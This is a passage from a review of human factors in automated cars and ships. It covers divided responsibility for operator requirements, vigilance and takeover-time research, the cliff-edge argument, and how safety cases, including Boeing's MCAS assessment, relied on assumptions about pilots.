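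### Several suppliers and one operator

Even a team with a good specialist may control only part of the operator's job. An engineer among the ten said their company often had no access to users and relied on the car manufacturer to say what was needed. A human factors expert working on components said their requirements depended on decisions about the whole vehicle. Another expert warned that if development were left to the teams alone, "nobody would take full system view".

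If one supplier provides the camera that watches the driver, another the driving software and a third the dashboard, all three could meet their specifications and the driver could still face three alerts at once during a takeover. Only someone responsible for the whole takeover would have a reason to test the three parts together.

For *Requirements Strategy for Managing Human Factors in Automated Vehicle Development*, Pir Muhammad, Knauss and colleagues (2024) interviewed 13 professionals with some knowledge of human factors, at 12 companies in several countries. None of them rejected the idea that clear ownership of human factors requirements helps, but they disagreed about who the owner should be. At one company, the person who set a team's priorities also worked half-time on user experience. A human factors expert at a supplier thought the job could not belong to a single group, because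 everybody could have an opinion on it.

Responsibility could also break down on the human factors side. An engineering manager said that the developers had always wanted human factors requirements, but that the designers who might have supplied them did not take part in the teams' joint planning. At another company, a specialist reported having no way to trace requirements. These accounts are good evidence of divided responsibility, but they don't show that it led to a particular bad takeover, because the researchers did not examine the finished cars.

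### Hype and retreat in shipping

Shipping had a different problem. For several years it was unclear who wanted autonomous ships and why. *Human-Centred Autonomous Shipping*, by Lützhöft and Earthy, describes how the idea became fashionable and then lost much of its appeal. In March 2013, a researcher presented a European project on an unmanned bulk carrier to 108 members of an international committee on navigation. They reportedly laughed and said, "Come back in 25 years". By 2018, companies were promoting such ships in earnest, and a Rolls-Royce video of a futuristic control room dominated the discussion.

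Lützhöft and Earthy's project brought together people from across the industry, starting with a workshop in Trondheim in October 2018. In 2021, the researchers held ten long conversations with 12 participants and later asked a panel of six to comment on the results. By then, the participants were more doubtful about large unmanned ships and expected people to stay involved for a long time.

Several participants said that technology companies had driven the discussion while shipowners watched. One panellist put the crew at only 5–10% of a ship's cost, which gave owners little reason to hurry. Another participant thought it better to employ "a guy with a hammer and a spanner" than to pay for all the backup equipment an unmanned ship would need. The panel noted an exception in Norway, where logistics companies wanted new ways to move their own goods.

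Part of the delay may depend on whether a project has a customer who intends to run the ship. A technology company can show that its software avoids collisions without deciding who will answer an alarm at night, but a company that runs the ship has to hire that person. If suppliers build demonstrations before they have such a customer, nobody urgently needs to define the operator's job. This is an inference from the participants' accounts, as Lützhöft and Earthy did not compare projects with and without a committed customer.

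Early supporters promoted ships with fewer people aboard as safer, assuming there would be less human error. A company that promises to remove people from a ship has little incentive to advertise how much work it is putting into the people who remain. One participant also blamed the regulations, under which each device has its own rules and nobody treats the ship as a system. A manufacturer can therefore satisfy the rules for its device without considering everything else on the bridge.

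Engineers also seem to have begun with the tasks that are easiest to automate. Lützhöft and Earthy estimated how much human skill each of a ship's systems requires and how far technology had come in replacing it. Much of the development had gone into the bridge, while maintenance, repairs and emergencies still depended heavily on people. They leave open whether this was an oversight or a deliberate strategy, but either way it is leftover allocation, in which people are given the tasks that have not been automated.

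Much the same happened with technology for crewed ships. Aylward (2022), in *Towards an understanding of the consequences of technology-driven decision support*, writes that the human is "seldom put first" in maritime technology design. Her research involved 65 bridge officers and 16 operators who advise ships from shore. Decision aids for crewed ships are the first step towards autonomy, but their effects remained largely unexplored.

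Lützhöft and Earthy planned to write a handbook but gave up because the industry had no concept of operations, an account of how people would use these ships. They concluded that so much else was unsolved that "Human Factors is not (yet) an issue". They had methods to offer "if someone decided what they wanted to do". Coming from two human factors specialists, this conclusion makes the delay look less like neglect. But a concept of operations has to state who watches the ship and from where, so human factors specialists could help write it instead of waiting for it.

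### Emergencies that engineers did not foresee

In *Engineer-Centred Design Factors and Methodological Approach for Maritime Autonomy Emergency Response Systems*, Asplund and Ulfvengren (2022) look for a cause in how engineering firms handle information. They argue that if an autonomous ship cannot bring itself to a safe state, it is in a situation that its engineers did not foresee or did not fully understand. Engineers cannot design the operator's task in detail for such a situation. Asplund and Ulfvengren therefore propose designing the engineers' workplace so that engineers learn sooner what operators face.

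The evidence comes from eight operators, not engineers, at two Swedish government agencies, one responsible for maritime safety and the other for road ferries. In three-hour sessions, they thought aloud while handling simulated emergencies on a traffic monitoring system. Each saw three to five of ten scenarios, which involved failed components, unexpected conditions or both.

In one scenario, a ship chose a new route after some of its components had failed. The operator checked the route, thought it looked correct and removed the warning without noticing the failures. In another, a ship was approaching an area where people were diving. An operator pointed out that much of today's work is phone calls, for example to ask whether there are divers in the water. That information would come from whoever had organised the dive, whom the ship's designers would probably never meet.

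Asplund and Ulfvengren infer that engineering firms depend on a few people who bring in outside knowledge and explain it to other departments. This fits the Swedish car interviews, in which knowledge also spread largely through personal contact. Asplund and Ulfvengren propose that firms support these people and quickly send reports from operations back to the developers. But they acknowledge that they did not study engineering organisations, so these proposals remain untested there.

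They also suggest an uncomfortable motive for neglecting the operator. When most of a ship's automation has failed, the operator relies heavily on the information the engineers have provided, and the engineers are then most accountable if it is wrong. A firm might therefore prefer to shut down its information services and leave the operator with basic controls. No firm in the study did this, but if the motive is real, hiring more specialists would not remove it.

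### Causes with less evidence

Funding is a likely cause, though these researchers did not measure it. If a grant or investor pays when a vehicle completes a route, the team will focus on that. The ferry milliAmpere2 carried the public with a safety operator aboard while the remote operator's role was still preliminary, so a demonstration can succeed without settling that role. Showing that funding causes the delay would require comparing projects' payment terms with the dates their human factors work began.

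A demonstration would test the human role if a typical user took over from the automation, but with the lead engineer in the seat it would test mostly the machine. One of the Swedish human factors experts liked that agile teams have to show their work regularly, although there might not be enough specialists to take advantage of it.

Start-ups probably have even fewer human factors specialists than large companies, but the interviews do not establish this because they document a shortage mainly at established manufacturers and suppliers. A company of 20 people may have no human factors expert at all, but it may also lose less information between departments because it has fewer of them.

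The least supported of the proposed explanations is that projects prefer physical ergonomics, such as seats, reach, noise and glare, because these are easier to measure than attention or judgement. An engineer can check a seat with a tape measure, whereas testing attention requires participants, a realistic task and a decision about what counts as good enough. One Swedish expert did say that human factors lacked the formal, mature tests found in other fields. But the interviewees said projects concentrated on screens and controls, not seats. At milliAmpere2, researchers had produced many studies of operators and passengers but only informal notes on glare and noise, the opposite of what we would expect if projects preferred physical ergonomics.

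### The case for waiting

Some developers have a good reason to put off defining the operator's task. A human factors expert at a supplier, one of the 13 professionals interviewed by Pir Muhammad and colleagues, said that teams working on autonomous driving can't break requirements down early on, when nobody yet knows what the technology can do or what limits its sensors have. This is a stronger argument than a complaint about cost or time, particularly coming from a human factors specialist.

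Suppose a ferry team expects fog to cause most of its problems. It designs a control room around poor visibility, trains operators for it and hires enough of them for foggy days. In trials, the cameras cope with fog but fail when low sun reflects off the water. The team has studied the human role early but prepared its operators for the wrong job, and has used up the time of specialists who were already scarce.

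Researchers sometimes also leave human factors until later. *Requirement Engineering Challenges for AI-intense Systems Development* (Heyn, 2021) identifies four problem areas: a system's operating context, its data, performance monitoring, and human factors. The paper takes up context and data first, a deliberate though debatable choice, because progress on them should help with the other two.

Early studies can also mislead because people can't reliably say what a job that doesn't exist yet will involve. Human factors researchers call this the envisioned world problem. One of the Swedish maritime operators compared the simulated job to a computer game and said that a fifteen-year-old could do it. Asplund and Ulfvengren took this as an exaggeration, and noted that operators who played down the expertise required kept demonstrating complex reasoning in their own sessions. A survey would have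 recorded only the operators' opinions. A prototype has a different disadvantage, since a firm that has invested in one may stop considering alternatives.

The same sessions suggest a way to study the job before the final system is known. Asplund and Ulfvengren deliberately left parts of the system unspecified. When operators wanted information that was not on the screen, the interviewers told them, and so learned what operators needed before anyone had built a control centre. But the conversations were unhurried, so they could not show how quickly someone would act in a real emergency. Early studies of this kind can help decide what information to provide, while takeover times need a more realistic test.

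A team also chooses some of the machine's limits, although the argument for waiting assumes that it discovers them. For example, the team decides whether a ferry stops by itself after losing its radio link, and how much of the surroundings the ferry's cameras show to a person ashore. A senior specialist at a car manufacturer told Pir Muhammad and colleagues that some big architectural decisions had to be made early, with the people responsible for the human side involved, and then left alone. Waiting makes sense for the wording of alarms and the layout of screens, which depend on trial results, but it is much harder to justify for cameras, radio capacity and stopping behaviour, because the team will decide these whether or not it has thought about the operator.

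### What a late change costs

Advocates of early human factors work usually argue that changes become exponentially more expensive as a project proceeds. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, for example, puts the increase at 60 to 100 times, but the best-known data behind such figures come from software engineering.

In *Software Engineering Economics* (1981), Barry Boehm plotted the cost of fixing software errors at different stages, using data from IBM, GTE, TRW and an American missile defence project. In large projects, fixing a requirements error after delivery could cost about 100 times more than fixing it at the start. In smaller projects, it cost only about four to six times more. People who quote the higher figure often leave out this difference, although it was in Boehm's original analysis.

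In *Are delayed issues harder to resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2017) examined newer data from 171 software projects, run between 2006 and 2014, and found that later fixes did not consistently take substantially more effort. All of these projects followed the same disciplined development method, so less disciplined ones might do worse. For systems that include hardware, NASA engineers estimated in 2004 that a requirements error costs from 29 to more than 1,500 times as much to fix in operation as at the requirements stage. These estimates support the claim that late fixes cost more, but the range is too wide to be of much use for planning a budget.

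These figures mostly concern errors, and none measures the cost of changing an operator's task. A badly designed human role may contain no error that a programmer could find, because every component can work as specified and still leave the operator too little time.

Software updates reduce part of the cost. A manufacturer can make the takeover warning come earlier in every car without a recall. It still has to test the new warning, and drivers used to the old one have to adapt. An update can't add a driver-monitoring camera to a car built without one.

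Staffing is different, because an extra operator costs the same per hour whether planned for early or added late. Suppose a company plans to run 20 ferries with one operator for every five, and then finds that one person can safely follow only two. It now needs ten operators on duty instead of four, even if it changes no software. Had it known this from the start, it could have designed ferries that need less help, chosen a different route or decided that the service was not worth running. With 20 ferries already in the water, it has fewer of these choices.

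## What people can and cannot do as monitors

A staffing plan that assumes one person can monitor five ferries will fail if that person can safely follow only two, however well the ferries work. Psychologists have studied such limits since the 1940s. Someone who supervises a machine has to stay attentive, notice a rare fault, understand it, choose a response and carry it out, possibly with skills they haven't used for months. These steps fail for different reasons, so a remedy for one may not help with another. For example, a loud alarm will make a bored operator look up but won't help them understand the fault.

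### Staying attentive

During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching their screens for German submarines. They were well trained and had every reason to try hard, yet they missed more and more signals as a watch went on. The Royal Air Force asked for research into the problem, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth devised the clock test.

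In *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Shalev describes an experiment in which a pointer moved round a plain white face in equal steps, one per second, and occasionally skipped a step. Participants had to report the skips, which came 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in 100 movements. Some watched for one or two hours without a break, while others did two half-hour sessions with a half-hour break between them. Those who kept going missed many more skips after the first half-hour and did not improve, but those who took the break recovered completely.

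*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a US National Academies book about tank crews and similar teams, reports that monitors' accuracy fell by about 10% in the first 30 minutes and then more gradually over the rest of a two-hour session. In later experiments by other researchers, the decline was typically complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

Bainbridge took this research to mean that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively monitor a screen for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. That claim is stronger than the data support, since someone who has lost 10% of their accuracy still detects most signals. That level of accuracy might be good enough for a factory inspector who sees dozens of faults a day. It is less reassuring for a ferry operator, who may face only one serious fault in a year and could miss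 it.

The decline often has a cause other than drowsiness. According to the National Academies chapter, participants in many experiments could still tell signals from the background as well as before, but they had to be surer before reporting one, perhaps because they had learned how rare signals were. The ability to tell signals apart declined mainly in very demanding tasks, with faint signals, rapid events or a heavy load on memory. An operator may therefore see a small mark on the radar and dismiss it because the last 200 marks were waves, and telling operators to stay awake would not correct this.

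How well people monitor also depends on the equipment. People generally detect sounds more reliably than visual signals, and they miss fewer signals when the signals last longer, up to about four seconds. Experiments on adding displays have had mixed results. In one, people watching three displays got worse from the first signal. In others, people watched between six and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, although they missed a fair number of signals throughout. The clock test is therefore a poor guide to how attention would change over a shift in a control room overseeing several ferries.

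Monitoring a partially automated car is somewhat like the clock test. In a 40-minute simulated drive with partial automation, participants had to watch for hazards that the car might not handle. They detected hazards less well as the drive went on, and did worse when hazards could appear in more places or when there was more traffic to check. They also reported high workload and stress.

### Noticing a rare fault

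Even an alert operator may be looking at something else. People with several things to do tend to pay less attention to equipment that has been working steadily, which is sensible most of the time. Researchers call this complacency when it leads an operator to miss a failure.

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simple simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. Participants steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic system watched for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant, either high or low, for some participants and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants were substantially worse at detecting the system's failures when its reliability was constant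 than when it alternated.

But when monitoring was the only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the system was. This seems to conflict with the clock test, where people also had nothing else to do. The signals in the two studies probably differed in how obvious and how frequent they were, and both affect detection. Still, the result suggests that monitors' other duties affect how well they detect failures. A ferry operator who also answers passengers' calls is more like the participants who had other tasks. A company could take away the calls, but a quiet enough shift would then start to resemble the clock test.

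Complacency does not always appear. In a simulated air traffic control task, people used a computer aid that pointed out possible conflicts between aircraft but occasionally failed to point one out. They did not miss more of those conflicts than people working without the aid, although the researchers had expected them to.

### Understanding what has happened

Situation awareness means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Steering a boat through a harbour builds this awareness, because each turn of the wheel depends on where the other boats are going. Someone who has stopped following a task that a machine performs is out of the loop, and has to build that awareness after an alarm sounds.

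Bainbridge describes industrial plant operators who controlled a process by hand and came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. They used that time to make predictions and decisions that would be useful later, rather than to memorise readings. Operators cannot get this knowledge from a display in an instant. An operator who has to act quickly after a period of passive watching has very little of it.

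In 1995, Endsley and Kiris used a navigation task for car journeys to test how automating decisions affects people who must take over when the automation fails. Participants received different amounts of help from an expert system, a program that recommends decisions, ranging from no help to having the program make every choice. When the program failed, people for whom it had made every choice took longer to decide for themselves. They had perceived the basic facts roughly as well as the others but had understood less of what those facts meant. People who had played a larger part in the decisions lost less of this understanding.

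This finding suggests that better screens may not solve the problem. A control room operator can see every kayak in the harbour and still be unsure which one matters. The finding also implies that checking whether a driver is looking at the road tests only part of what the driver needs.

### Acting with skills seldom used

Airline pilots are among the best-trained monitors in transport, so they are a demanding test of whether automation erodes skill. Researchers had 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots, with an average of almost 18,000 flying hours, fly a simulator with different parts of the automation switched off. The pilots were somewhat rusty at steering by hand, but they mostly stayed on course and had kept the basic skill. Only two said they at least sometimes practised flying with both the autopilot and the display that tells pilots how to steer switched off.

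Keeping track of the flight was harder. Without the computer that normally manages the route, only one of the 16 pilots completed the arrival, the approach and the climb away from an abandoned landing without a significant error. Seven misjudged when to abandon the landing, and three descended below the minimum altitude.

The researchers also secretly disabled the warnings for failed instruments and introduced three faults. They found that pilots could notice a fault without knowing what to do about it. When an altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but only 11 checked the other altimeters, and 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was false, 15 pilots slowed the aircraft until the stall warning went off, and half the group set it off at least four times.

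Pilots whose thoughts wandered more during the session tended to make more navigation errors. This fits the idea that skills fade when people stop following what the automation does, but the study had only 16 pilots, and the correlation may have other causes. It also had no comparison group of pilots who had spent their careers in less automated aircraft. The copilot had instructions not to point out problems, which made the task harder than on a normal flight.

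### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) connects these weaknesses in one argument, mainly about industrial plants but with some examples from aircraft. It begins with a designer who regards the operator as unreliable and tries to remove them. The designer can also make mistakes, which become a major source of trouble. The operator is still needed too, because somebody has to watch the automation and take over.

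Taking over requires practice that the automation has removed. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new setting with a few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. After months of watching, an experienced operator may have lost this skill, and then can't easily tell whether an odd reading is due to a fault in the process or to their own clumsy correction. People usually have to take over when something is already wrong, so they need to be more skilled and less busy than average at that moment.

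The evidence from the 747 pilots supports only part of Bainbridge's argument. She expected physical skills, especially fine timing, to deteriorate without use, but the pilots had kept theirs reasonably well. Her account of knowledge fits the pilots better. She argued that people retrieve what they use often, and that they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. She worried that the first automated plants relied on operators who had learned their jobs by hand, and that later operators would not get that chance. A driver who learns in a largely self-driving car would be in the same position as those later operators.

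Asking the operator only to watch and to call a more experienced colleague doesn't avoid these problems, because the colleague also needs practice and watching is itself difficult. An alarm can replace the operator's attention, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Operators who are required to write down readings can copy the numbers without taking them in. Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it no longer can, so Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

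Bainbridge called it "an impossible task" for a person to monitor a computer chosen to make better decisions than people. If a company installed the computer because it decides faster and takes more into account than a person, the person can't check each decision as it happens and can judge only whether the results look acceptable. And if the company chose it because human judgement was inadequate for the job, it is unclear on what basis the person should overrule it.

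That conclusion is too strong for much of transport. A passenger who doesn't know how a car plans its path can still see that it is heading for a wall. The conclusion applies better to subtle errors, such as a ship following a route that looks reasonable but depends on a faulty sensor.

Bainbridge still recommended automation in some cases. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the machine should do it. If the process can safely wait several minutes, a person can work out what is happening and respond. If a failure develops within seconds, the response has to be automatic, and if engineers can't make it reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the system. For cases in between, operators can practise responses in a realistic simulator until they are second nature.

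A small ferry that can hold its position in calm water is a much easier case for a human monitor than a car at motorway speed, because the ferry can stop safely most of the time, which gives the operator time to think. Training can't prepare operators for every fault, because nobody can simulate one they have not thought of. Bainbridge therefore recommended teaching general strategies, and found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to think for themselves. The most successful automation may require the most spending on training, even though it seldom needs anyone to step in.

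### How quickly drivers take over

Researchers usually define takeover time as the time from a takeover request or critical event to the driver's first braking or steering. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The mean takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but the means for individual groups and conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

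The slowest result in that range came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they had little reason to hurry. Drivers took over in an average of 2.25 seconds in urgent situations, compared with 3.95 seconds when there was no pressing danger. Slow takeovers partly reflect people using the time available to them, and neither end of the range is a human limit. Zhang and colleagues therefore call for more research on the difference between how fast drivers can take over and how fast they are motivated to.

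Takeover time also depends on what the driver was doing beforehand. Holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds on average, while looking at something without holding it added only 0.29. Closed eyes added 1.19 seconds, although few studies tested this. Drivers were one second faster the second time they took over in an experiment. This is encouraging for training, but it makes the results harder to apply to customers, whose first real takeover may come after months without one.

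Nearly all of these studies used simulators, and only five used a real car. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles and includes real-world figures. Across 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, the manufacturers' average times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. These short times may be less reassuring than they look, because the drivers were probably mostly test drivers, who would have been expecting to take over.

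Averages are also the wrong basis for a safety limit, because a minority of drivers need much more time than the rest to take over. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that individual times could be far longer than the means in the meta-analysis, and that collisions come from the outliers. If a car gave every driver only the average time, a large share would not respond within that time.

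Liang and colleagues define the time budget as the time the car allows for a takeover, and the takeover buffer as the time left after the driver responds. With a budget of seven seconds, a driver who responds in three has a buffer of four. A driver who needs nine has a buffer of minus two, so the car reaches the limit of its abilities before anyone is in control. Earlier reviews that Zhang and colleagues discuss suggested that less than seven seconds was too little for a fully distracted driver, and that ten seemed adequate, depending on the driver and the circumstances.

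A much longer budget isn't necessarily better. Drivers may think a very early request is a false alarm because they can't yet see any reason for it. The car's sensors also have to detect the problem that far ahead, which may not be possible when an obstacle appears suddenly.

### From first touch to stable control

A hand on the wheel is weak evidence that the driver has effectively taken over. Liang and colleagues distinguish physical readiness from the first conscious input, which researchers commonly identify by a steering movement of more than two degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than 10% of the way. Getting the hands and feet into position seems to be largely a reflex and takes about the same time in different situations, but the time needed to work out what to do varies.

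Even the first deliberate movement can come before the driver fully understands the scene. A driver who brakes hard after two seconds may have noticed the stopped car ahead but not the lorry behind. An experiment that measures only the time to the first input would record this as a fast takeover. Martens and Zhang raise the same concern about the meta-analysis, which measured how long takeovers took but not how well drivers carried them out.

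Schwarz, in a conference paper on automated driving, cites data suggesting that drivers may take about 15 seconds to regain control after a highly automated system has been driving, and up to 40 seconds to steady the car fully. These figures are consistent with an average of 2.72 seconds because they describe a later stage of the same process.

The choice of measure matters because the distances differ widely. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 76 metres in the average first-response time from the meta-analysis, 139 metres in 5 seconds, 278 metres in 10, 417 metres in 15 and more than a kilometre in 40. These distances assume that the car keeps its speed, although it may begin to slow down when it makes the request. A driver who takes 40 seconds to settle is only steering less steadily over that distance, which matters a great deal in roadworks and very little on an empty road.

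*A human factors perspective on automated driving* (Kyriakidis, de Winter and colleagues, 2017) reports interviews with 12 researchers about the human side of self-driving cars. One of them, Thierry Bellet, argued that if drivers must be able to take back control in critical situations, cars will need larger safety margins and lower speeds so that drivers have time to rebuild their situation awareness. Roads would then carry less traffic than they do with ordinary driving, and one of the main promised benefits of automation would be lost.

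### Takeovers at sea

On a ship, the person who takes over may not be on the bridge. *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, 2025) uses an existing situation, a junior officer calling the captain to the bridge, as a stand-in for a call for help from an autonomous ship. The two are similar because, from the captain's point of view, the ship has been running itself until the call.

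In the researchers' questionnaire, 47 qualified ship's masters estimated how long they took to reach the bridge and understand the situation well enough to make decisions. Their estimates averaged 2.9 minutes in an emergency and 6.1 minutes for a routine call. The longest were 10 and 30 minutes respectively. Nine masters put their emergency response at five minutes, in which time a ship at 18 knots travels about 1.5 nautical miles (2.8 kilometres). More experienced captains did not report shorter times.

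These figures were recalled rather than measured, and they include the walk to the bridge. They are most relevant to a ship with a small crew who can rest until the automation calls them. For someone already in the control room, Wróbel and colleagues cite estimates of around 20 seconds or more. Even 20 seconds would be too long for the hypothetical ferry operator who had 15 seconds to deal with a drifting kayak.

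Asked about the most stressful call they could remember, 27 out of 37 captains said the officer on watch had handed over effectively, but only 18 said the bridge alarms had been effective. A colleague can explain that the engine has failed and that the ship to starboard isn't answering its radio. On an uncrewed ship, the automation would have to explain this, and the captains' answers suggest that current alarms don't do it very well.

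### What helps a monitor

Many people take over successfully at short notice, particularly if the danger is obvious and the right response is simple. In the few studies that compared types of alert, drivers responded about 1.4 seconds faster to a sound or vibration than to a purely visual request. But Liang and colleagues report that drivers given little time to take over tend to react quickly but also overreact and drive worse.

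Prompts can restore attention that has faded. In one version of the clock test, participants also waited for a telephone message. When it came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder, their performance rose sharply, but waiting for it had made them worse overall. A camera that tracks a driver's eyes can give such prompts when they are needed. It can confirm that the driver is facing the road, but not that the driver knows why the car in front is braking.

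Practice also helps, within limits. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes an experiment in which people practised a detection task over several hundred trials until it became automatic, and their performance then held steady throughout the watch. People who trained with frequent signals also did better later, even when signals were rare. A control room could therefore give operators many simulated faults before their first shift. But the task has to be predictable enough to practise. The 747 pilots who reported training for puzzling instrument readings handled the three faults no better than the other pilots.

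Planned breaks are the simplest measure, and they completely restored performance in the clock test. They require a second qualified person to take over, which is possible in a control room but not in a private car.

An imperfect monitor may also be part of a safer system. Suppose that, over a certain distance, people driving unaided crash twice, while an automated car gets into 20 situations that would end in a crash if nobody stepped in. The monitor has to resolve more than 18 of them for the combination to be safer than unaided driving. If there are only four such situations, the monitor has to resolve three. Better technology lowers the standard that the monitor must meet, but it also gives them less practice and more reason to look away, so the share they resolve may fall. Whether the total risk goes up or down depends on whether the number of situations falls faster than the unresolved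 share rises, and takeover times from a simulator aren't enough to determine that.

### Doing without the monitor

Some human factors researchers would rather avoid creating the monitor's job than improve it. Young and Stanton (2023), in *To automate or not to automate*, propose a "cliff-edge" principle, under which designers should hold automation back until it can take over the whole task with perfect reliability. Human involvement would stay high and then drop suddenly, instead of declining step by step through levels of automation at which a person has to supervise.

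Donald Norman argued in 1990 that automation causes trouble when its ability is intermediate. A poor system fails often enough to keep its user alert, and a perfect one doesn't need a user. When a system handles nearly everything, people come to rely on it and then have to step in at the worst moment. Norman advised improving such automation or removing it.

Young and Stanton make exceptions for systems that handle a narrow task requiring either little conscious thought or a faster response than people can manage, such as stability control in cars. In the interviews by Kyriakidis and colleagues, Stanton called this background automation. The person drives, and the machine intervenes if they brake too hard, drift out of the lane or fail to brake for an obstacle. This reverses the usual roles by giving the monitoring to the machine, which doesn't get bored.

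Young and Stanton would also use the sensors to inform drivers instead of replacing them. Adaptive cruise control uses radar to keep a set distance from the car in front. The same radar could warn drivers that the gap is closing too quickly and leave the braking to them, which would keep them in practice and involved in the driving. But Young and Stanton acknowledge that drivers who can see better, for example with a night-vision display, may respond by taking more risks.

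Google reached a similar conclusion from a trial of its self-driving cars. In the early 2010s, it let employees who were not on the development team use the cars for motorway commutes, on condition that they watched the road and stayed ready to take over. Cameras in the cars showed that some soon stopped doing so. One turned around at motorway speed to look for something on the back seat. Google gave up on a product that drivers would supervise and concentrated on cars that would not need a driver.

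Instructions alone were not enough to keep the employees in this trial attentive, even though they had promised to pay attention and knew that the car was experimental. But Google did not publish the trial as a controlled experiment, with rates of inattention or a comparison with ordinary driving, in which people also reach for things on the back seat. The trial also does not show how the same employees would have behaved with a camera that warned them each time they looked away, or with a system that switched itself off if they continued.

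The weakest part of the cliff-edge principle is its requirement of "perfect reliability", which no transport system has. A developer who took it literally would never release anything. Young and Stanton expected full automation of driving to be several decades away. A level 4 car is a compromise because it drives without a monitor, but only in certain places and conditions. The cliff edge is then at the boundary of the service area, although these cars may still need help from remote staff.

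Young and Stanton also take seriously the harm that waiting could do. They cite modelling by Kalra and Groves in 2017, which suggested that introducing automated vehicles when they are only slightly safer than human drivers could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 15 to 30 years, compared with waiting for near-perfect ones. Young and Stanton question whether such estimates account for automation's effects on its users. If supervising an automated vehicle makes people perform worse, the vehicles will save fewer lives than expected.

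How much harm the cliff-edge principle does therefore depends on whether a particular partial system makes driving safer overall, which the argument for the principle doesn't establish. If a supervised system would prevent 100 deaths a year and a fully automated replacement is ten years away, holding the system back would lead to 1,000 more deaths. If it would cause more deaths than it prevents, holding it back would save lives. Background automation reduces the loss in the first case, because emergency braking can prevent many of the same crashes while the driver keeps driving. The remaining loss would be any safety gained from letting the machine steer and control the speed for long stretches, along with the comfort that many customers are paying for.

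## How testing and certification accept untested assumptions about people

Before putting a supervised vehicle on the road, developers write a safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a particular use. Many safety cases count a person as a barrier, meaning something that stops a fault from becoming an accident. Engineers test a backup brake, which is also a barrier, but they may take the person's response from a guideline or from a trial much easier than a real emergency, and regulators have accepted this.

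### How a person lowers a risk rating

Suppose engineers recognise that an automated bus might fail to detect a parked lorry, and they assume that a control-room operator will notice and stop the bus within five seconds. They can then give this hazard a lower rating, because the assumed response makes a crash less likely and may make it less severe if the operator reacts late but still slows the bus before impact. A lower rating usually means less demanding requirements for the bus itself, so an optimistic assumption about the operator can lead to a cheaper sensor or one fewer backup.

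The result depends heavily on the assumed chance of a correct response. Suppose the bus gets into a dangerous situation 100 times in 100,000 hours, and the authority accepts one crash in that time. If the operator responds correctly 99% of the time, there is one crash and the bus passes. Lowering that rate by about a fifth, to 80%, raises the number of crashes to 20, because the operator now misses 20% of the situations instead of 1%. To pass with this operator, the bus could get into only five dangerous situations in 100,000 hours.

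Several alarms at once can have a similar effect. Suppose operators do respond correctly 99% of the time when one alarm sounds, but only half the time when several sound together, which happens in ten of the 100 situations. On average, the 90 situations with one alarm lead to 0.9 crashes and the other ten lead to five. The total of 5.9 is almost six times the limit, yet a test with one alarm at a time would still confirm the 99%. These numbers are invented, but a real safety case can go wrong in the same way.

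*Considering human/machine interactions*, a guide for developers of autonomous vehicles by Bloomfield, Fletcher and Khlaaf, says that where safety depends on a particular human response, developers need to find out whether people can give it. It describes the safety driver, who sits in a test car ready to intervene, as the last layer of defence. This layer weakens as the car improves, partly because drivers get used to not being needed. It also weakens because engineers correct the dangerous behaviour that drivers notice and report, so the behaviour that remains tends to be hard for drivers to notice.

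As an extreme example, suppose the first version of some software makes 100 dangerous mistakes. Safety drivers catch 90 of them, and engineers correct exactly those 90. The next version makes only the ten mistakes that the drivers missed. If the company's new safety case assumes that drivers will still catch 90% of mistakes, it will expect one crash from these ten, when it should expect closer to ten.

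### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. The aircraft's new engines tended to push its nose up when it was already flying at a steep angle to the airflow. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that counteracted this by moving the horizontal tail to lower the nose. It worked only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted, and a high reading from one of the two angle sensors was enough to activate it. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading was still too high five seconds later, the software moved the tail again.

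The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents and recommends changes, but can't impose them. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how Boeing assessed the hazard of MCAS activating when it should not. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem, could counteract it with the ordinary controls without exceptional skill or strength, and would act immediately to relieve the force on the control column. It also assumed that if the tail kept moving, pilots would recognise a runaway stabiliser, a known failure, and follow the procedure for it, which includes switching off the electric motor that moves the tail.

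Boeing used these assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with the rules and guidance of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. On this basis, Boeing rated the hazard "major", the second lowest of four categories, below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". A major failure might reduce the pilots' control or increase their workload. The rating determined how reliable the equipment had to be. If Boeing had assumed that some crews would respond too late, it might have rated the hazard catastrophic. FAA guidance does not accept a design in which a single failure can be catastrophic.

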